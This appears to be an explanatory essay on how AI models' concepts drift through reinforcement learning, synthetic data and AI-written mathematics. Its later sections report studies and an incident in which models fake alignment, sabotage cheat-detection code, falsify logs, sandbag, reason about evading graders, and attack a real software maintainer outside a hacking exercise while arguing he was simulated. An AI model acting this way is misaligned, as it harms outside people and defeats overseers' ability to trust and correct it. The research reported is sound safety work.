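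In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German, with a reward that depended only on the German. The English got worse as the German improved, because the English only had to be useful to the second agent. Rewarding English to which a language model assigned high probability helped to preserve the grammar, but a fluent sentence could still have the wrong meaning. The best results came from also requiring the English to identify the picture that the original sentence described. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward has the same weakness as the language-model reward, because it doesn't check whether the meaning is right.

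Lu and colleagues (2020) needed neither pictures nor a separate language model in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. They started with a student trained on human language and repeated three steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task for a short time.
2. Have the teacher write a set of examples.
3. Train the student to imitate the examples, then discard the teacher.

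The student drifted less than agents trained the ordinary way and did better at the task. It never received the task reward directly. It learned only from a limited sample of what the teacher had learned, and it seems to have picked up the teacher's useful habits more easily than its odd ones. All three studies used small models and looked at the agents' messages, so they provide evidence about drift in the agents' language but don't show whether their internal concepts changed.

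### The case for leaving human data behind

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human data limits what AI can achieve. They say that useful human data is running out and can't contain discoveries nobody has made. Human graders impose a limit too, because they can't reward a good idea they fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton therefore propose that agents learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or the strength of a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own.

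Silver and Sutton expect such agents to reason in non-human ways, and doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They point out that an AI trained to imitate people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People abandoned these ideas by testing them against the world. An AI that only imitates people would inherit their errors, and Silver and Sutton warn that it would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

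This is a strong argument for letting AI systems replace human theories that are wrong, but a weaker reason to expect them to lose everyday concepts. People who stopped explaining rivers by spirits still had a concept of a river. Measured rewards create a separate risk, drift of use. An agent rewarded for a student's exam results could have an accurate concept of learning Spanish but act only on what raises the mark, like the bridge model that schedules repairs to pass inspections. Silver and Sutton propose that users' feedback should continually adjust which measurements count. That would keep people in control of the agent's goals, provided they notice when a measurement stops tracking what they want. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that moving away from human data and ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

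Learning from experience can include learning from people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes humans. An agent that lived among people would have to predict what they do, which would give it a reason to represent their concepts even if it had never trained on human writing. An agent that learned only from simulations or laboratory instruments would have less reason to represent them.

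Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by two of its investors, says the company's planned "superlearner" is meant to discover all its knowledge through experience, without pretraining (Huang and Lin). In June 2026, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it was worth $5 billion and had hired six people it calls cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He and his cofounder called synthetic data "a big mistake" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

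If Silver's plan works, the resulting system will have no human text to keep its concepts close to human ones. The small changes researchers have found in pretrained language models after reinforcement learning would then be a poor guide to it, and AlphaZero would be a closer comparison.

### What successive copying does

The second loop has no new experience to learn from, only text from earlier models. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, gives the simplest picture of what happens. Suppose the curve starts with variance σ². Draw M samples from it, fit a new curve to those samples, throw the old one away and repeat. A sample is slightly less spread out around its own average than around the true one, so with the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the expected variance after t rounds is

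σ² · (1 − 1/M)^t

With M = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. The centre also wanders, because each sample's average is slightly off. Its expected squared distance from the starting point is

σ² · [1 − (1 − 1/M)^t]

which comes to about 0.63σ² after 100 rounds, or a typical distance of 0.8 standard deviations. Eventually the curve shrinks to a single point, typically about as far from the original centre as one random draw from the original curve. Copying has destroyed the variety without usually going far outside the original range.

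Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss of variety in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text that was already likely and lost rare material. They also began to produce text that the original model would hardly ever have written. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when each generation's training included 10% of the original data.

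The jackrabbit passage is nonsense made from ordinary concepts. A model that forgets a rare kind of mortar but still represents walls has lost a human concept, while a model that groups buildings in a way no architect has thought of has gained a new concept. Measures such as KL divergence can rise in both cases, so a rise doesn't show which change occurred. A crosscoder trained on the first and last models could help distinguish them. Losing a rare distinction can still cause an ontology mismatch if an instruction depends on it.

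Collapse also depends on discarding the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data each round with adding the new data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, they proved that the expected error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the data is replaced. When the data accumulates, the expected error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its value after the first round, because the extra error from round i shrinks as 1/i². Experiments with language models, image generators and models of molecules showed the same contrast. The bound holds even after 100 rounds, when only 1% of the data is original. But the collection keeps growing, so each model needs more training than the last.

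An invented model shows what human data would have to do if the error in each round did not shrink. Let D(t) be the distance from human text after t rounds, e the error added each round, and a the share of that distance that human data removes:

D(t+1) = (1 − a) · D(t) + e

The distance settles at e/a, where the amount removed, a · D, equals e. With a = 0.1 the limit is 10e, and with a = 0.01 it is 100e. Without human data, the distance grows by e every round indefinitely.

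This reassuring result assumes that a model's errors don't get worse as it drifts and that human data covers the subject. If drift adds a further b · D of error each round, the limit rises to e/(a − b), and there is no limit once b is as large as a. On topics that only AI systems have written about, a is zero, however much human text there is about other topics. This could matter as AI-written scientific papers enter the training data.

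In practice, developers come closer to adding synthetic data to human data than to replacing human data with it. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pretraining mixture that was about 40% synthetic data and a further 15% web text rewritten by models. For Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a model rephrase human passages and checked that each version kept the original meaning. Rephrasing should preserve human concepts better than generating text from scratch, because every passage starts from something a person wrote. *G-Zero* (2026) calls strong filtering essential, because unrestricted training on a model's own outputs risks collapse.

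Filtering also makes the second loop more like the first, because keeping only the solutions that pass a test acts as a reward. In the bell-curve example, suppose each round keeps only the higher half of a very large sample. The first round moves the centre up by 0.8 standard deviations and cuts the variance to 36% of what it was. Later moves get smaller as the variance shrinks, and the centre stops about two of the original standard deviations above where it started. Unlike copying alone, selection moves the curve in a consistent direction, but only until there is no variety left to select from. To keep going, the process would need a new source of variety, such as exploration or contact with the outside world.

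### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filters select text by its content, but models can also pass on traits through text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When a model was fine-tuned on number sequences from a misaligned model, some of its answers also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

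The effect needs closely matched starting models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass the traits to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to see for a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that training the teacher changes its weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η · JᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

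δ · (η · JᵀJδ) = η · |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to δ, and the guarantee disappears.

This derivation does not require people to have a name for the trait, so a model could in principle pass on an unfamiliar concept through text that looks harmless. Nobody has demonstrated this. The experiments used preferences and misaligned behaviour, which people already know how to measure.

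Developers who pretrain each new model from fresh random weights should be largely protected from this effect, which requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. But developers often go back to a base model and train it on the outputs of a version of that same model that has been through reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did while building R1. They could check for the effect by training a second, unrelated model on the same outputs. If a change appeared only in the student that shares the teacher's starting point, it would probably have come from the shared weights, and reading the training text would not have revealed it.

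## Scientific and mathematical work produced by AI

AI systems now write proofs and research papers that later models will train on. If a system made a discovery using concepts that people lack, other models could learn those concepts from the scientific literature. Networks that learn from raw measurements are the simplest cases to study, because they have no human text to copy.

### Good predictions in unfamiliar terms

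Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained networks on videos of moving systems, including a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. A physicist describes a rigid double pendulum with four numbers: the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle is changing. The networks had to find such numbers from video alone, in two stages:

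1. One network learns to predict the next frames after compressing the current ones into a list of numbers. The researchers then estimate how many independent quantities the list contains.
2. A second network compresses the list to that many numbers.

The method found four variables for the rigid pendulum and six for an elastic one, where stretching adds a length and its rate of change. The variables predicted future frames accurately, but physicists couldn't always tell what they represented.

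The unnamed variables may just be mixtures of familiar quantities, so they don't show that the networks discovered new physics. If the two angles are a and b, a network could store u = a + b and v = a − b instead without losing information, because a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2. The same is true of any reversible mixture of all four variables. The pendulum therefore determines how many variables a good predictor needs, but which ones it uses can depend on accidents of training.

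A later paper, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), found that variables learned without further constraints often jumped abruptly as the system moved, a result it called "highly disorganized". With added constraints that favour smooth change, the variables followed smoother paths and were easier to analyse. But u and v change as smoothly as a and b do, so favouring smoothness isn't enough to make a network learn the physicist's variables.

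A network can also predict well without a concept that physicists consider essential. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. Newton explained these paths by a force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers tested whether the model had learned anything like this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the model a little data on a new quantity and looked at how it extrapolated. A model that already organised orbits around forces should extend a few examples of force in line with Newton's law. This model didn't, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

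The model didn't need forces to predict orbits. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and how their speed varies along the way, decades before Newton explained why. Kepler's rules are enough to predict where a planet will be next month, but not what happens when a rocket fires its engine. Vafa and colleagues found a similar limitation in models that missed the underlying mechanics. Models that did better on their probes also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on those mechanics.

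*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces did not appear in the model's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It looks for the explanation in inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training build into it.

Neither experiment found a coherent alternative to human physics. Vafa and colleagues showed that their model lacked Newton's concept but left open what it had learned instead. The model might have learned a compact description of orbits that no physicist has thought of, or a large collection of rules of thumb. Both experiments show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of shared concepts, at least for a network that has never seen human text.

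### Proofs that experts could follow

The systems that produced the major proofs of 2026 had learned from human text, including mathematics. People can also read a proof, although it records only what the system wrote, not the system's internal features.

People can understand some AI results without new ideas, however strange the search that produced them may have been. The Jacobian conjecture held that a certain kind of function built from polynomials can always be reversed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample in three dimensions, a function that meets the conjecture's condition but sends several points to the same place. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that the counterexample fits in one social media post and that other mathematicians could easily check it.

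The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture contains more ideas. The conjecture concerns functions p that take a string of n bits x and output a number from 0 to 1, and that can be written as polynomials of degree d. The influence of bit i is the average squared change in the output when that bit flips:

influence of i = average of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial maps bits to numbers between 0 and 1 and its output varies much at all, some bit must have a fairly large influence on the output. The chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T. If the conjecture is true, a classical computer could imitate the algorithm on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the answer hardly depends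 on the rest.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷, where v is the variance of the output. A research system that Turturean ran, built on a non-public Anthropic model, produced the mathematics. He calls the proof elementary and names several human papers that inspired its steps.

In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rewrote the argument for other experts, dividing it into four main steps and tracing how each one draws on and extends earlier ideas. One of those ideas is the fractional certificate, which researchers had studied for more than a decade. For a function that outputs only 0 or 1, a fractional certificate gives each bit of an input a weight, so that any set of flips that changes the output has a total weight of at least 1. Suppose the function outputs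 1 when at least two of three bits are 1, and the input is 111. Changing the output takes at least two flips, so a weight of ½ on each bit is enough, for a total of 1.5. An ordinary certificate can use only weights of 0 and 1, so it would need a total of 2.

The new part is an inequality that connects these costs to influence:

largest influence ≥ 4 · A₁ · A₀

A₁ is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, with inputs where f = 0 counted as zero. A₀ is the same average, but with inputs where f = 1 counted as zero. In the three-bit example, the cheapest certificates give A₁ = A₀ ≈ 0.27, so the inequality guarantees that some bit has an influence of at least 0.29. The largest influence is actually 0.5. As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved the inequality even for ordinary certificates. Lovett and Zhang had already proposed using fractional certificates to prove the conjecture,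 but the main step of their plan was a different inequality, to which Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample. The AI proof uses the same human concept, fractional certificates, with an inequality that is true.

Other people soon used the new inequality. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) combines a special case of it with an existing framework to get a shorter proof. The paper has the same date as Blanc's exposition, 10 November. On 8 November, Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof but that human experts had. This is a clear case of addition, since the new idea extends human concepts and people have learned it.

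People have also defined and named an idea from an AI proof about multiplying matrices. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that about n^2.25 steps are enough. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists several outside researchers who soon proved the result in other ways or extended it. OpenAI's proof showed that a fast method must exist but didn't supply one. Pass (2026) built an explicit method in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. He generalised one of OpenAI's constructions and developed it into a theory of "polynomial packings", which are ways to replace many multiplications of polynomials with fewer.

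Mathematicians have also identified which parts of the proof were new. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics OpenAI released that October, lists a theory by Volker Strassen and several other standard tools as reused. The new tool applies to tensors, which are arrays of numbers like matrices but with three or more dimensions. When several blocks of a tensor share variables, older methods keep at most one block per shared variable. The new method keeps them all, with a small fixed penalty. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, also describe a principle about blocks that share a factor as central to the proof. Two groups of readers picked out much the same ingredient, which suggests that it is a definite idea people can learn.

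In November, OpenAI proved that no method can beat the exponent 2.25. The 111-page manuscript is harder to assess. It gives each tensor a "price" that behaves like a distance, and Maier describes the crucial case as a tripod with three equal arms, so that part of the argument can be pictured. At the end of November, however, Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed something OpenAI had missed, which was that one step in the proof solved a separate problem open since the 1970s. If so, readers could understand at least that step well enough to see why it mattered.

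### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Under the Riemann hypothesis, certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

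Alpöge published a four-page note outlining how the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proved a related statement about curves using polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity. (The polynomial x³ has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 0.) Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, an established tool that connects functions on different groups of symmetries. The parts of the proof also seem mostly familiar. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on a very early look the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large areas of human mathematics.

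The proof is hard to understand despite its familiar parts. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier wrote a few days after the release that nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

However, the proof's length exaggerated its difficulty. Alpöge first put the length of a prose version at more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and said that the real one was 60,000 and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. It proves exactly the same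 theorems, so most of the original lines can't have been essential.

A proof can still lack an explanation after its code is shortened. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo presents a 265-page guide that he wrote with the help of several AI models. The guide works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the computer-checked proof uses. But the guide's main inequality rests on thirteen hypotheses that it states in classical terms and doesn't prove. The computer-checked proof fills these gaps, but people don't yet have an account of how.

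So far, this work looks like an enormous combination of human tools, including at least one new idea, that nobody can summarise, and it is too early to say whether anyone will. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof was much shorter, and the people who explained it had seen it before the announcement. Experts can also recognise a new idea in a machine's work on this subject when it is in a more manageable form. In August, Claude produced an earlier result about the distribution of primes. James Maynard of Oxford then told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

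### What a proof checker anchors

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof before they understood it because Lean checks every step against fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after a day of tests. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Several checkers then accepted the proof itself.

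These tests tie the theorem to human concepts. The words "zero" and "real part" in the final statement mean what mathematicians mean by them, because the definitions come from the library. Without the tests, an AI system could redefine a term and prove something easy under a famous name. The formal statement can also differ from the written one. Maier points out that OpenAI's main theorem about matrix multiplication allows algorithms to use division, while the formal version checked in Lean does not. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, but the check does not cover the theorem as written.

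Nothing similar anchors the intermediate ideas in a proof. Suppose a proof defines a "blorp" as a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, then uses several lemmas about blorps to prove a theorem about primes. If "blorp" were replaced with its definition throughout, the proof would be longer but still work. The new term is only an abbreviation, so it can't make a false theorem provable. Lean therefore doesn't need to test whether a definition is natural, useful outside the proof, or understandable to a person.

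This affects training when developers reward models for proofs that Lean accepts. The reward is much stricter than one for a correct final answer, since a lucky guess or a proof with one invalid step earns nothing. But like other outcome rewards, it doesn't depend on whether the steps use human concepts. The steps therefore stay familiar mostly because of the model's pretraining and the libraries the proof builds on.

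A readable paper that accompanies a checked proof doesn't always explain that proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to its Lean proof. If they are right, someone who studied the written proof might learn ideas that the Lean proof never uses. To rule this out, mathematicians would have to check that the main steps of the two proofs match, as well as their conclusions.

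### AI-written science as training data

A model can learn a new concept from an AI-written paper in the same way it learns one from a human-written paper, even if no person ever understands the concept. The paper goes online, a developer collects it for pretraining, and the next model can pick up the concept while learning to predict the text. If that model writes more papers using the concept, later models will have more text to learn it from.

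The amount of such text is probably growing quickly. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. According to Quanta Magazine, about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, and the true share is probably higher.

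These figures are weak evidence about changes in concepts. A disclosure of AI use may refer to anything from polishing the English to writing a complete proof, and arXiv's moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", which are unlikely to contain many new ideas. Most AI-written papers may repeat existing concepts more than they replace them. A smaller number of important results could have more influence, because other researchers and AI systems will build on them. No one has measured how this work affects the concepts of later models.

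Science has always changed human concepts, so a model that learns new ones from the literature isn't necessarily moving away from people. Many of Newton's contemporaries found a force acting across empty space unintelligible, but schoolchildren now learn about it. People can also learn from machines, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess puzzles seem to have done. But researchers had selected those puzzles for them, and Newton's theory reached schools through generations of teachers and textbooks.

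Human explanations also help keep later models close to human concepts. In repeated training on AI output, human text can limit drift only on the topics it covers. When Pass defines polynomial packings or Blanc and colleagues explain why an inequality is true, the next model can train on a human account that connects the new idea to concepts people already use. If nobody explains the Riemann proof, the next model can train only on the code and whatever AI systems write about it.

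Mathematicians currently have little incentive to do this work. Blanc and colleagues received no payment from the companies involved and don't intend to submit their exposition to a journal or conference. Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs used to be a good proxy for human understanding, and that mathematicians should now give academic credit for a "motivated explanation" as they have for a new proof. The workload is also growing. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, and Aaronson wondered whether people would ever have time to digest so many solutions.

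Delaying explanation may also do harm. In September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. By November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to produce a proof that solutions of these equations can break down. Tao thought the proof's strategy was broadly clear and followed a route experts had expected, though the proof still needed to be written up properly. This outcome is better than he had feared, and the proof is much easier to learn from than the Riemann proof.

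AI systems can help with the explaining, as they did for Blanc and Rubinstein. But a model may describe an unfamiliar idea in familiar words that don't quite fit it, so a person still has to check the explanation against the proof. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, asks contributors to disclose how much of a paper AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. Developers could use those answers to identify work that nobody claims to understand and leave it out of pretraining until somebody has explained it.

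## Whether the concepts behind human values still guide behaviour after reinforcement learning

Learning a new way to multiply matrices need not change a model's concept of consent, because whether a proof is correct or a chess move is good never depends on whether somebody agreed to something. A model could therefore acquire unfamiliar mathematical concepts while keeping its ordinary concepts of harm, consent and honesty.

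Moral concepts come under more pressure when a task involves other people, or when a model can earn its reward dishonestly. Suppose a hospital trains a model to enrol patients in drug trials and rewards it for every enrolment with a signed consent form. A confused patient signs without understanding what the trial involves. Training could have affected the model's concept of consent in two ways:

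- The meaning could have shifted, so that consent now just means a signed form. If someone asks whether the patient has consented, the model answers yes.
- The concept could be intact but no longer decide what the model does, which is drift of use. The model answers that she hasn't consented, and enrols her anyway.

Researchers can detect the first change just by asking the model questions to which they know the right answers. To detect the second, they have to compare the model's answers with its behaviour.

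### Misconduct that spreads along human lines

Some of the best evidence that human moral concepts still organise a model's behaviour comes from models that behaved worse after training. In the original 2025 experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They tested it on eight open questions they had selected, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

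Under the persona selection model, the human concept of malice connects the insecure code with these answers. But most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still normal, so fine-tuning had not completely replaced the Assistant.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers traced this effect to a persona feature in GPT-4o, and they also produced it with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples made it behave well again. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training mostly changed which character the model played and left its concepts of good and bad conduct in place.

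Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a less artificial cause of misbehaviour than rewarding bad answers, in which a model learns to cheat because cheating earns reward. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks could pass the tests. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

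These rates don't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers had taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it. Changing the instructions was more informative. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same, and the model cheated in much the same ways. The difference was whether cheating counted as betraying the person who had set the task, which is a human distinction.

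MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair the model with standard safety training on conversations. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. The training had evidently restored the influence of its moral concepts in conversation but not on those tasks.

### Misaligned actions without a villain

In those experiments, misaligned actions came with a recognisably bad character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for such a character in their OpenAI study of o3, the model whose vocabulary had drifted. They examined a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded capability and came before any safety training, and found no case of the model taking on a villain's persona. The model also gave no misaligned answers or reasoning on a selection of MacDiarmid's tests, including Betley's questions. It rarely managed to cheat on its training tasks,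 so misconduct spreading from cheating can't easily explain what it did.

The model still took misaligned actions in many tests. In one, the developer's instructions pushed it strongly towards a goal, and it could avoid penalties by falsifying a log. Late in this stage of training, it took misaligned actions in 95.2% of runs. In another test, the model answered a private survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades if its answers seemed too power-seeking. The share of runs with misaligned actions fluctuated during training, with no significant net change. The rates rose in some tests and stayed high in others, so reinforcement learning didn't create all of this behaviour, but it also failed to remove it.

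Reasoning about graders and oversight grew more consistently. In the survey test, for example, the model reasoned that the board couldn't check its answers, then that a hidden evaluation might compare them. The share of runs in which it suspected a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks tested alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the chain of thought why the model took the misaligned actions.

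The researchers also had trouble determining what the model believed about its situation. It used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. When they pushed its activations along a direction meant to separate tests from real use, the results were mixed, and in some cases pushing either way removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that the distinction between evaluation and deployment was not the right concept for this model. This is a small ontology mismatch, but it matters for safety because people would like to ask a model whether it thinks it is being watched and understand its answer correctly.

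OpenAI's later training reduced misaligned actions in the log test to 0.7% of runs, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to stop writing about the grader. But misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether the model would deliberately score badly to avoid losing its abilities.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

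An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a model's moral judgements with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The exercise was also connected to the real internet, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise a software project maintained by a stranger. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

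Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, and its concept of harm may have worked normally. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the situation in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. From each version, they either let the model carry on or stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

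With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. Its concept of harm was accurate enough for it to answer correctly, but had no visible effect on what it did next.

An explicit instruction had much more influence than the facts that made the attack wrong, which had not changed the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Three violations are still worrying, but the contrast suggests that the model's conduct depended more on whether someone had forbidden the attack than on whether it would hurt anyone.

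Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of the gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in the replay.

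Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In some of those runs, the model dismissed the harm because it decided that the target was simulated.

Many of the arguments for that conclusion were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers to the question of whether the maintainer was real. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. 12% of Mythos 5's answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial. Its answers also included the circular argument that the exercise must have a way in and this was the only one left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

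Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments all supported the conclusion that let the model continue. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact a real person. A model arguing that the maintainer was real had plenty of sound arguments and less need for bad ones. A fairer comparison would include exercises with a simulated maintainer, to see whether the model ever argued badly for stopping.

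Two other findings support this interpretation. Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. When the researchers questioned it after every turn of the runs with all 16 clarifications, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in separate incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

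A person reading such a chain of thought would see familiar moral words used in their normal sense. The model would seem to be checking whether anyone could get hurt and concluding that nobody could. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the misconduct in another incident for this reason. A model may keep human words and the human concept of harm, but have false beliefs about where the concept applies that stop it from guiding the model's behaviour.

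### How common the behaviour is

The replay covers one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They recorded how often a model tried to complete an attack on someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons the models gave in their chains of thought when they didn't go through with it.

| Model | Tried to complete the attack | Main reason for not doing so |
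|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
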